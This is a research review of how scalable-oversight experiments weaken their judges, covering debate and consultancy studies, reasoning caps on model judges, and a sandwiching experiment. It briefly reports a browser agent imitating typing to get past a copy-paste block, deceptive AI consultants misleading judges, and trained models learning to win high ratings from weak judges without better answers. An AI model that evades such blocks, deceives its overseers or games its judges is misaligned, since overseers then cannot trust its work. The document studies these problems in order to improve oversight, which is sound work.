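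Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried to measure AI use among online survey participants. In July and August 2025, they gave a five-minute survey about drones to 50 people on Prolific, a recruitment site for research participants, and 49 on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They recorded typing, copying and pasting, and asked at the end whether people had used AI. They flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk workers for AI use, though nobody on Prolific admitted to it. Earlier research had estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise text.

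Pang and colleagues recruited the readers who answered QuALITY questions under time pressure on Mechanical Turk in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Repeating the test there now might measure chatbots' performance as much as people's, because workers could use chatbots to answer the questions.

Even the 8% may underestimate AI use in an oversight experiment. Xu and Malkin looked for AI use in written answers, mostly by checking whether people had pasted in text from elsewhere. That check would miss a judge who photographs a multiple-choice question, asks a chatbot and clicks on the answer it gives.

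Secret AI use distorts the results most when it happens in the group that is supposed to work alone. Suppose judges are right 55% of the time without help and 75% with an assistant, and experts are right 95% of the time. The assistant closes half of the gap between unaided judges and experts. If one in five of the unaided judges secretly asks a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, the group's measured accuracy rises to 61%, and the assistant appears to close only 41% of the gap. The assistant looks worse only because the experimenter has partly compared it with another AI.

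The easiest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with only 50 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. The request also stopped some browser agents, which are AI systems that can fill in a web form by themselves. In tests in February 2026, Claude's and Gemini's agents refused every time the survey included the request, while Perplexity's completed it in 7 of 30 attempts.

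Blocking copy and paste worked less well. On Mechanical Turk, at least 27.5% of participants still seemed to have used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as replying "yes" to an open question. Another 13.7% of the responses had no typing data, which suggests that the participants had tampered with the survey's code. Claude's agent got around the block by imitating typing. Removing people who finished suspiciously fast wouldn't have solved the problem, because suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes and everyone else about six.

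Screen recording is stricter. Recchia and colleagues required it throughout the web research in their second study. With 106 judges, 48 questions each and about 20 minutes per question, that comes to nearly 1,700 hours of video to check. They paid judges $17.50 per question, or $840 each, for a total of about $89,000 before bonuses. Xu and Malkin consider recording a last resort because it invades privacy and people can still get around it. For example, a judge whose laptop is being recorded could search on a phone.

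In a supervised room, someone can watch for people using their phones. Worledge and colleagues held their court experiment in person, with separate rooms for students with and without the AI assistant so that neither group knew about the other's conditions. The 66 students each received a $100 gift card, $6,600 in total, and a free dinner for reviewing 12 cases, which took at most two hours after the training. Xu and Malkin paid their online participants $15 an hour. Supervision also limits the experiment to people who can come to the room. Xu and Malkin suggest that recruitment sites could instead offer locked-down browsers like those some universities use for exams, though these wouldn't stop someone from using a second device.

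Experimenters can also write questions whose answers aren't online. For their second study, Recchia and colleagues had an expert write new Lojban questions and worked with specialists to alter existing law and surgery questions, so that pasting a question into a search engine wouldn't turn up the answer. This approach takes expert time, and the questions lose some of their protection once they are published. It also does little against chatbots, which can work out answers they haven't seen. GPT-4 got 75% of these questions right.

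## Restricting how much of the text a human judge can read

Experimenters can hide most of the document and let the judge think about the rest for as long as they like. Limiting only the judge's time and tools leaves the whole document available to them.

Irving and colleagues proposed this limit in 2018. They wanted to test debate between agents more capable than the judge, but most AI systems of the time were less capable than people. So they gave the debaters an advantage in knowledge instead of thinking ability, by showing them information that the judge couldn't see and capping how much of it they could pass on.

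### A judge who sees a few pixels

The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from four or six randomly chosen pixels. Its accuracy on such pixels was the baseline. In a debate, two agents saw the whole image and took turns revealing a pixel to the judge. One agent argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Neither could lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels.

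| Pixels shown | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar names its digit in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last column, where the task differs from the baseline. In the random-pixel baseline, the classifier chose among ten digits. When the liar had to name a digit in advance, the classifier compared only two, although the honest agent had to beat all nine possible lies to win. The third column keeps the ten-way choice, and debate there added 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six.

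The agents could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. This made it easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, probably because the honest agent couldn't point to the gap where an 8 would have a stroke. A debater who can only quote from a story has a similar problem when trying to prove that something never happens in it.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won, but these were informal games.

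### Debates about a hidden story

Michael and colleagues applied the same limit to text and human judges in 2023. Nineteen people at New York University, including 12 members of its debate team and six of the researchers, acted as both debaters and judges. The researchers took questions from QuALITY-HARD and kept only those that needed more than a sentence or two of context. The judge saw the question, the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, but not the story.

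The judge began by stating how likely each answer seemed. Both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, then the judge and the debaters took turns until the judge ended the debate. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. The website highlighted these quotations so the judge knew they were genuine. It also held back each debater's text until both had finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer. In consultancy, the single adviser had twice as much space, so the judge could see the same amount of text per round.

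Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04). On average, they saw 3.5% of the story in debates, or roughly 970 of its 27,700 characters, and 5.8% in consultancies, so they saw more of the story in the format where they did worse. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes claims more believable, because a judge can give some credit to a claim that the other side fails to refute. A consultant has no opponent and has to rely on quotations instead.

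The researchers estimated that accuracy could reach at most 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key. They did not measure unassisted accuracy, but judges usually started out close to 50% confident in each answer. If unassisted judges would have been right half the time, debate closed 80% of the gap between 50% and 92.5%, and consultancy closed 56%.

Debate's advantage over consultancy is only just statistically significant after adjusting for differences between judges (p = 0.0487). The researchers introduced consultancy four months after the debates began, when the mix of participants had changed.

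### The price of another round

Without some cost, a patient judge could keep a debate going until the debaters had quoted the whole story. Michael and colleagues therefore scored judges as follows:

Score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × number of extra rounds

Before the deduction for rounds, a judge who assigns 50% to each answer scores −1, and one who is certain of the right answer scores 0. A judge who is 90% sure of an answer loses 0.15 points if it is right and 3.3 if it is wrong. Judges get the best average score by reporting their actual confidence.

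At 500 characters of quotation per round, revealing a whole story would take about 55 rounds, and the deduction for the extra rounds would total 2.7 points. An extra round is worthwhile if the judge expects to learn more than 0.05 bits from it, where one bit is the difference between having no idea which of two answers is right and being certain. To learn that much, an undecided judge would have to become about 63% sure of one answer. For a judge already 90% sure, Michael and colleagues calculated that a rise of two percentage points would be enough.

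| Setting | Accuracy | Average rounds | Information gained per round | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 bits | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 bits | −1.24 |
| Debate between GPT-4 models | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 bits | −1.20 |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 bits | −1.16 |

Only judges in the human debates scored better on this measure than they would have by answering 50% at the start and stopping there. Judges in the other three settings scored worse than that, even though they were right at least 74% of the time.

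Overconfidence explains much of this. A judge of human consultancies who claimed to be 74% sure every time would have averaged about −0.83 before the deduction for rounds. The actual judges averaged below −1 even without the deduction because they were sometimes very sure of wrong answers, which their accuracy alone would not have shown.

The scores only determined a judge's place on a leaderboard and did not affect their hourly wage, so judges' real incentives may have differed from the ones in the formula. Some judges stopped too early, and Michael and colleagues think this was because judging another round took effort that the formula didn't count.

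The judges had unlimited time to think about what they had already seen, but each new piece of evidence carried a penalty.

### Debates between AI models

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid QuALITY stories from human judges, but used GPT-4-Turbo for the debaters and consultants. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy of the model, which like the judges couldn't see the story, picked the most persuasive one. Every debate had three rounds and at most 900 words in total.

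In the main test, 21 judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. On a separate set of 24 questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

So people can sometimes guess the answer without reading the story, even when they feel undecided. If the judges in the New York experiment could also have guessed 60% of the answers correctly, debate closed 74% of the gap there instead of 80%.

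Khan and colleagues cite a ceiling of 89%, which unhurried readers scored on QuALITY-HARD. They consider this too low for their own questions, because they kept only those that every unhurried reader had answered correctly. Debate closed 97% of the gap to a ceiling of 89%, or 70% of the gap to a ceiling of 100%.

A judge who has read a debate about a story knows part of the plot, so both teams let each person judge only one question per story. After removing unclear and easy questions, Khan and colleagues had 200 questions left for all their human experiments. Model judges don't remember earlier debates, so researchers can give them the same stories repeatedly. Researchers still use the hidden-text design with model judges, for example in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025).

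### Why judges chose the wrong answer

For their main tests, both teams read the transcript of every session that a human judge got wrong and recorded the causes of the error, except that Michael and colleagues left out the sessions with GPT-4. An error could have several causes. The table shows the percentage of wrong verdicts that each cause contributed to.

| Cause | Michael and colleagues: consultancy | Michael and colleagues: debate | Khan and colleagues: consultancy | Khan and colleagues: debate |
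|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| Honest side used the evidence poorly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| Judge overlooked a clear argument or key evidence | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| Judge's intuition was misleading | 24% | 29% | 3% | 5% |
| Answer was hard to show with quotations | not recorded | not recorded | 5% | 26% |
| Judge made an invalid leap of logic | not recorded | not recorded | 4% | 2% |

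The percentages for Michael and colleagues are rough because they come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each column, while Khan and colleagues had 161 in total. But in both experiments, judges often went wrong because they never saw the decisive passage. A dishonest consultant could leave it out, or an honest debater could fail to find it.

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In feedback sessions, Michael and colleagues' participants worked out ways to resist them. One was to use the consultant as a slow and unreliable way of reading the story, by asking for specific lines from parts the consultant had avoided, or even for lines chosen at random.

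GPT-4 was much worse at deceiving people. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its clumsy lies were easy to spot. This may be why debate had no advantage over consultancy with GPT-4, since an opponent had little deception to expose.

### Hiding the story or allowing a short look

Earlier debate experiments on QuALITY, including the one with a 90-second limit, let judges see the story briefly and found no benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues argue that a judge who can skim the story may learn more from it than from the debaters, and so pay little attention to the arguments. Hiding the story makes judges rely on the debate, and the researchers think it also better imitates judging AI systems that know far more than the judge.

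This is plausible, but their experiment can't confirm it, because they changed other things too. The earlier debates ended after one rebuttal at most. In the new ones, debaters always had to expect another challenge, which may have discouraged lying. Judges could also ask questions. Michael and colleagues acknowledge both differences, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also lists length, questions from the judge and the hidden story as the three possible explanations.

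Khan and colleagues' results make one of these explanations less likely. In some of their debates, a human judge could comment after each round, while in others the judge only read the finished transcript. Accuracy was identical, so debate could help without the judge's comments. The effect of length is harder to rule out, because even the finished transcripts contained three rounds. The debaters were also AI models instead of people.

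The studies also compared debate with different baselines. In the earlier two-turn experiment, the comparison group had quotations and access to the story, and was right 74.8% of the time. Khan and colleagues' comparison group had neither and was right 60% of the time. Hiding the story lowers unassisted accuracy so much that almost any genuine evidence should help, whether or not anyone argues about it.

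Of the 16 judges who answered Khan and colleagues' survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments. Much of the benefit of debate in these experiments may therefore come from an opponent who finds the passages that a dishonest adviser would leave out.

A cleaner test would give the same debates to two groups of judges, one with 90 seconds to look at the story and one with no access to it. Each would need a comparison group that saw only the quotations. If debate helped only the judges who couldn't see the story, Michael and colleagues would be right about the effect of skimming. That result would also make debate less promising, because people who supervise AI systems can usually look at some of the evidence themselves.

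### Missing facts and missing skill

A reading limit is a reasonable way to simulate having too much to read. Irving and colleagues described the full image in their pixel experiment as a stand-in for "information beyond human scale". A supervisor with a million lines of code to review may similarly have to rely on the lines an AI system points out.

Limiting how much a judge can read can't simulate a supervisor who reads the relevant lines but doesn't understand them. In these experiments, once a debater had quoted the decisive passage, the judge usually needed no special skill to understand it, so it is not surprising that Khan and colleagues attributed so few errors to invalid logic.

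In Irving and colleagues' example of the harder case, two AI systems debate a proof that is thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One says the first mistake is in a certain lemma, and the other replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. Showing the judge the lemma doesn't settle the dispute if the judge doesn't know what most of its words mean. The debaters would have to keep breaking the dispute into smaller pieces, and the hidden-story experiments don't test whether people could follow that.

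Some knowledge may also be impossible to quote. Michael and colleagues mention an experienced specialist's intuition and patterns that a system has learned from a very large number of examples. A debater relying on such knowledge might know the right answer but have no short passage to show the judge. QuALITY questions rarely raise this problem because a few quotations usually settle them.

Experiments that hide no text may still mostly test gaps in the judge's knowledge rather than in reasoning. Carro and colleagues asked questions about unfamiliar science and technology that were hard because of the facts involved and required little reasoning. One was whether the supercomputer Frontier was the first public exascale machine or only a petascale one. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks.

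Khan and colleagues also tested a gap in ability without hiding any information from the judge. GPT-4 debated questions from general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and a weaker model, Claude 2, judged the debates. The debates did not make Claude 2 more accurate, and the researchers suspected that it was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit.

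## Limiting a model that acts as judge

Khan and colleagues used a less capable model, Claude 2, as a weak judge of debates between GPT-4 models. Experimenters can also weaken a judge by restricting what a model sees or how long it reasons, then run the same model again without the restriction.

### How the limits carry over

Experimenters can enforce most limits on a model more easily than on a person. They can hide a document by leaving all or part of it out of the prompt, and prevent search or code execution by not connecting the model to those tools.

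Taking away tools may not weaken a model much. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of models that judge very long videos, found only marginal gains from tool use.

The closest equivalent to a time limit is a ban or a cap on written reasoning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, called one way of enforcing a cap "budget forcing". As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes it, the software inserts the marker that normally ends the model's reasoning when the model reaches the cap. It can also add the words "Final Answer:" so that the model gives its best answer so far. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) capped the reasoning of judge models and allowed them only a few more tokens afterwards, so that they couldn't keep reasoning in the answer.

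Many providers offer a choice of reasoning effort, such as low, medium or high. This changes how much a model tends to write but doesn't set an exact limit. Grayzel (2026) warns in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* that these settings aren't comparable between providers.

A cap also has no effect if the model never reaches it. In *TimeStampEval* (2025), a Gemini model typically used 600 to 850 reasoning tokens on a search task under caps ranging from 1,000 to 20,000. Researchers should therefore report both the cap and how many tokens the judge used.

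### A limited model and a smaller one

A smaller model may lack knowledge or skill that extra reasoning cannot supply. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as judges, each at six levels of reasoning effort. The judges read records of AI agents doing long computer tasks. For each action, they had to decide which subgoal the agent was pursuing, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the action made progress towards it or completed it.

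The researchers compared these decisions with human labels using macro-F1. This measure scores a judge separately on the "yes" and "no" cases and averages the two, so a judge can't do well just by always giving the more common answer. The largest model without reasoning and the smallest with maximum reasoning had similar averages:

| Decision | Largest model (Sol), no reasoning | Smallest model (Luna), maximum reasoning |
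|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal? | 94.5 | 97.7 |
| Is it possible? | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Did the action make progress? | 69.5 | 52.8 |
| Did the action complete it? | 67.8 | 93.3 |
| Average | 74.8 | 75.7 |

The two judges had different weaknesses. Without reasoning, Sol was poor at recognising completed subgoals, but its score on this rose to 94.3 with maximum reasoning. Luna was poor at recognising progress, scoring no higher than 53.6 at any level of effort. If an experimenter matched a restricted judge to a smaller one by average score, the two could still fail on different cases.

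When the judge is a smaller model, experimenters also need to measure how much less capable it is. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between two models' Chatbot Arena ratings as its measure of the gap in general ability. Chatbot Arena is a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Its ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of the time.

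The same gap in general ability can matter a great deal in one task and not at all in another. Engels and colleagues model skill at a task as flat up to some level of general ability, then rising, then flat again once an AI has mastered the task. For example, two superintelligent players would always draw at noughts and crosses, whatever the gap between them. They also acknowledge that Arena ratings may partly reflect what people like rather than how capable an AI is.

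### Debate on nine tasks

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared judges that lacked a text with judges that were simply weaker models. They used nine sets of questions and gave the judge two possible answers to each question:

| Type of task | Questions | Hidden from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY; BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles); GPQA (very hard science questions) with an expert's explanation | The article or explanation |
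| Closed | MMLU (school and college subjects); TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods); PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles); GPQA without the explanation; GSM8KQA (school mathematics solved in code) | Nothing |
| Multimodal | MMMU (college questions with images) | Nothing |

Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Debates had three rounds, and the researchers instructed the models to use at most 150 words per turn. On the extractive tasks, software marked for the judge whether each quoted passage appeared in the article. The researchers sampled 128 questions from each set and made about five million model calls in total.

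The judges also answered every question alone. On the extractive tasks, they did this once without the article and once with it. The other tasks had no article, so a judge working alone saw everything the debaters saw.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
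| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

Every judge did best on the extractive tasks when it could read the article, so debate only partly made up for withholding it. On the closed tasks, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped those two judges a little or not at all. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read the images in MMMU, and debate made no significant difference there.

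Kenton and colleagues suggest that training may have put debate at a disadvantage. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so the models may be unfamiliar with judging a debate.

By default, the judges, which were older models, answered without writing out any reasoning. This hardly limited them, since letting them reason first either made no significant difference or made them less accurate, perhaps because they then attended less to the debaters' better reasoning.

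The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. Human judges of hidden stories rarely went wrong in this way.

Kenton and colleagues then looked at cases where the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 88% of extractive, 84% of closed and 71% of multimodal questions. In consultancy, judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they rejected far more of its wrong answers, but also some more of its right ones. Training a model on the verdicts from consultancy would risk reinforcing its mistakes.

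### Weaker judges with nothing hidden

In 2026, Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from their judges but weakened them by choosing models that were smaller, cheaper or older than the one that wrote the solutions. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. In both formats, a proposer defended its own solution, and the debate format also included a critic.

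| Task | Proposer and critic (problems solved alone) | Judge (problems solved alone) | Change in macro-F1, debate minus consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
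| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The two small changes were not statistically significant. In the other three pairings, debate lowered the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message.

A gap in problem-solving ability doesn't predict whether debate will help. Two of the code pairings had almost the same gap (8.5 and 8.7 points), but debate added 14.0 points in one and 1.4 in the other. The critic's skill at spotting errors and the judge's tendency to check mattered more.

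Elasky and colleagues also kept the transcripts from the first pairing and changed only the judge. They replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the 122B model, and separately tried a simpler set of instructions:

| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
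| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (not significant) |

The larger judge benefited much less from the critic. But about half of the original gain disappeared when only the instructions changed. The original instructions told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. In a sample of debates where the smaller judge had wrongly changed its answer, it tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic mistakes. The instructions had accidentally weakened the judge, which made debate look more useful.

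Simpler instructions didn't help every model. They lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because it gave more verdicts in a form the software couldn't read. In debates, the share of readable verdicts fell from over 99% to 87%, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model judged badly.

### Where more reasoning stops helping

The experiment by Wang and colleagues shows in the most detail how a judge's performance changes with its reasoning budget. The table shows the average macro-F1, with the output tokens per task in brackets. The token counts include the verdicts, so they are well above zero even without reasoning.

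| Effort | Sol (largest) | Terra | Luna (smallest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 (2,069) | 77.2 (1,961) | 71.0 (1,932) |
| Low | 78.4 (2,706) | 75.6 (2,609) | 70.6 (2,309) |
| Medium | 80.1 (3,631) | 76.2 (2,925) | 71.3 (2,942) |
| High | 81.5 (4,900) | 77.1 (4,168) | 72.9 (6,713) |
| Extra high | 82.0 (7,072) | 79.3 (7,192) | 74.5 (11,736) |
| Maximum | 82.0 (12,004) | 80.9 (18,266) | 75.7 (18,111) |

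Sol's score leveled off at about 7,000 tokens, while the two smaller models were still improving at about 18,000. All three remained far below the human score of 95.4.

Other judges level off sooner. In *PlaylistEval*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 51.7% at its minimal setting, with 364 output tokens, and 59.2% with 1,035. Nearly doubling the output to 1,948 tokens raised the score only to 59.7%. The main difficulty was finding the relevant evidence in the video, and more reasoning did little to help with that.

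Grayzel had models grade 200 proofs of olympiad problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass-or-fail verdicts matched those of human graders 84.0% of the time at both its default and its high setting, although the high setting cost four times as much. A judge that failed every proof would have matched them 71.5% of the time, so 84.0% is less impressive than it looks. The judges also had a correct proof to compare with, which left less for them to work out.

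Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) compared much more extreme limits in *SLMJury*. They gave 13 small judges either 10 tokens for a one-word verdict or up to 8,192 tokens to reason first. The larger budget raised the accuracy of the smallest Llama model from 43.2% to 65.5%, but lowered that of Microsoft's Phi-4 from 89.6% to 87.2%. Eight of the 13 judges did better with the short limit on mathematics, while eight did better with the long limit on general reasoning.

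Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found almost the opposite pattern. They ran the same Qwen3 models with and without reasoning. The gains from reasoning were largest in mathematics and coding, and small or even negative on questions of safety and knowledge.

The two results probably differ because Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, so judging a mathematics solution mostly meant comparing two numbers. Zhang and colleagues asked judges to choose between two responses, so the judges had to check the working. Experimenters who want to weaken a judge by limiting its reasoning should therefore withhold the correct answer.

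A limited judge can also do more damage in training than you would expect from its accuracy. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models on the verdicts of judges that had learned to reason briefly or at medium length. Models trained with the brief judge earned high ratings sooner, but they also learned more ways to get high ratings from it without giving better answers.

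### Why a token cap differs from haste

A model allowed a little reasoning can do worse than one allowed none, whereas a person with one minute to think should do at least as well as a person with none. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) tested a model on MMMU, where it answered questions rather than judging answers. The model scored 68.9% with reasoning turned off and 61.6% with a cap of 1,024 tokens. Its score rose to 67.7% with about 2,000 tokens and levelled off at 76.0% with about 16,000.

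People who know they have only a minute can skip the less important checks and answer in time. A model that doesn't know about its token cap may spend all its tokens setting out the problem and be cut off before it answers. *Concise-9B* (2026) found that answers were least accurate when the reasoning reached the cap, although this was partly because hard problems need more reasoning. Laddha and colleagues had to leave three models out of their comparison because they always reason first and would have used up all ten tokens before giving a verdict.

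Lower effort settings, or training a judge to reason briefly, may imitate haste better than a cap that cuts its reasoning off, since the model can finish reasoning. But Terra scored lower with low effort than with no reasoning. An experimenter who limits a judge to a small reasoning budget should also test it with no reasoning, to check that the limit doesn't make its judgments worse than they would be without any.

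### Repeating the test, and what the model remembers

Model judges don't remember earlier sessions, so the same judge can answer the same question with and without a limit. They also cost much less than human judges. Grayzel paid about $0.0016 for each proof GPT-OSS-120B graded, roughly a ten-thousandth of what Recchia and colleagues paid people to judge each question.

Results still vary between runs. When Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B four times on the same 200 proofs, its agreement with human graders ranged from about 83% to 88%. Some of this variation was chance, and some may have come from different companies hosting the model. A difference of two or three percentage points between a limited and an unlimited judge therefore means little if the experimenter ran each only once.

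A model may also have read the hidden text during training. Kenton and colleagues think this matters more for BoolQ than for QuALITY, because models probably know many of the facts in Wikipedia articles. But QuALITY's Project Gutenberg stories are publicly available online, so a model may remember some of those too.

Testing the judge without the text gives a rough idea of how serious the problem is. If the judge scores well above 50% on questions with two options, it either remembers the text or can guess from the wording. Khan and colleagues' human participants also beat chance without the story, so guessing alone can explain part of such a score. Using a text published after the model's training would rule out memory, but the judge could still guess.

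## A sandwiching experiment with a five-minute clock and no web search

On 4 November 2022, Bowman and colleagues published the first test of Cotra's sandwiching proposal. They gave people hard multiple-choice questions and an AI assistant that often made mistakes, then checked whether the people and the assistant together did better than either alone.

### Two tasks and one assistant

One task gave participants five minutes for each QuALITY question, which wasn't enough time to read the story. The other used MMLU questions, most of which come from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. It had no time limit, but participants mostly lacked the specialist knowledge the questions required.

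The data-labelling company Surge AI recruited five people for each task and paid them at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for right answers. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone.

The assistant was a 52-billion-parameter language model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants could talk to it but not retrain it. Its input included the QuALITY story but not the question, which participants had to ask themselves. The assistant tended not to contradict itself, so Bowman and colleagues added a reset button that cleared the conversation. For each answer, participants chose one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a blind guess) to 100%.

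After each question, the researchers revealed the correct answer so that participants could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Nobody could give this feedback when supervising a model on questions without known answers. But it doesn't seem to have helped much, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Any benefit from practice would have favoured the unassisted condition, which came last, though fatigue could have had the opposite effect.

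### The rules on search and calculators

The ban on web search appears only in the description of the unassisted condition, where participants had to work without the model "or any other outside resources". Bowman and colleagues also published the instructions for the assisted QuALITY task, which don't mention the web or calculators but do encourage participants to search the story to check that the assistant's quotations are real. MMLU participants received slightly different instructions.

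The researchers probably meant the ban to cover both conditions, because sandwiching rules out written material from experts. They also write that participants had "limited ability to fact-check the model". If some participants searched the web during the assisted questions, part of their improvement came from searching, not the assistant. This would matter more for MMLU, where participants had unlimited time and a search could settle many questions of law or history.

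Calculators could have mattered too. MMLU participants learned to distrust the assistant's arithmetic, which a calculator would have let them check.

### Closing part of the gap

| Accuracy | QuALITY, five minutes | MMLU, no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 48.6% | 57.2% |
| Participants alone, majority vote | 50.0% | 66.0% |
| Assistant alone, simple prompt | 59.2% | 57.2% |
| Assistant alone, best method | 66.9% | 65.6% |
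| Participants with assistant | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Participants with assistant, majority vote | 86.0% | 78.0% |
| Expert reference | 93.5% | 90.0% |

In the best method, the assistant wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and a model trained to predict human ratings picked one. For MMLU, the assistant also saw five solved examples first. Confident participants counted for more in the majority votes.

People using the assistant beat the assistant's own best result by about ten points on both tasks. The margin of error on their average is between four and eight points, depending on how often they missed the same questions, so the advantage is probably real but its size is uncertain.

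For individual participants, the share of the gap closed is:

QuALITY: (76.8 − 48.6) ÷ (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 ÷ 44.9 = 63%

MMLU: (75.4 − 57.2) ÷ (90.0 − 57.2) = 18.2 ÷ 32.8 = 55%

These figures compare individuals with groups. The QuALITY reference is the majority vote of three unhurried readers, and the MMLU reference is an untested guess at how a committee of experts would score. If majority votes replace the individual scores, the share of the gap closed rises to 83% on QuALITY and falls to 50% on MMLU.

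The share of the gap closed also doesn't show how much the participants contributed. Someone who copied the answers from the assistant's best method would have closed 41% of the gap on QuALITY and 26% on MMLU without doing any oversight.

People can outscore the assistant without checking its answers. Suppose a participant knows 43% of the MMLU answers and guesses the rest, which would produce the observed unassisted score of 57.2%. (The 43% is the chance-corrected accuracy, (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where k is the number of options.) With the assistant, the participant answers the questions they know and copies its answers to the rest. If 57.2% of the copied answers are right, the participant scores 75.6%, almost exactly the assisted participants' actual score. The same calculation for QuALITY gives 72.0%, about five points below the actual assisted score.

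The assistant was probably less accurate on questions people didn't know the answers to, so these estimates are likely too high. But they show that much of the improvement could have come from knowing when to defer. Recchia and colleagues raised this concern, so they chose questions that participants would know little about.

### The two excluded participants

Bowman and colleagues excluded two participants from the results above, both of whom had beaten the assistant's best score without help. One was the speed-reader, who scored 89% on QuALITY, and the other scored 84% on MMLU. They thought the MMLU participant was unusually good at trivia, although they couldn't completely rule out cheating in either case.

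Adding the excluded participant back raises average unassisted accuracy from 48.6% to 56.7% on QuALITY and from 57.2% to 62.6% on MMLU. The assistant's best result is still about ten points higher on QuALITY, but its lead on MMLU shrinks from 8.4 points to 3.0. Even without that participant, the majority vote of the other four was as accurate as the assistant on MMLU. MMLU therefore only just met the requirement that the model be more capable than the participants.

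Bowman and colleagues did not report the two participants' scores with the assistant, so the assisted averages can't be corrected in the same way. If the assistant made no difference to their scores, the share of the gap closed would be 61% on QuALITY and 53% on MMLU, close to the original figures. If it lowered their scores to the level of the other participants, the shares would be 55% and 47%.

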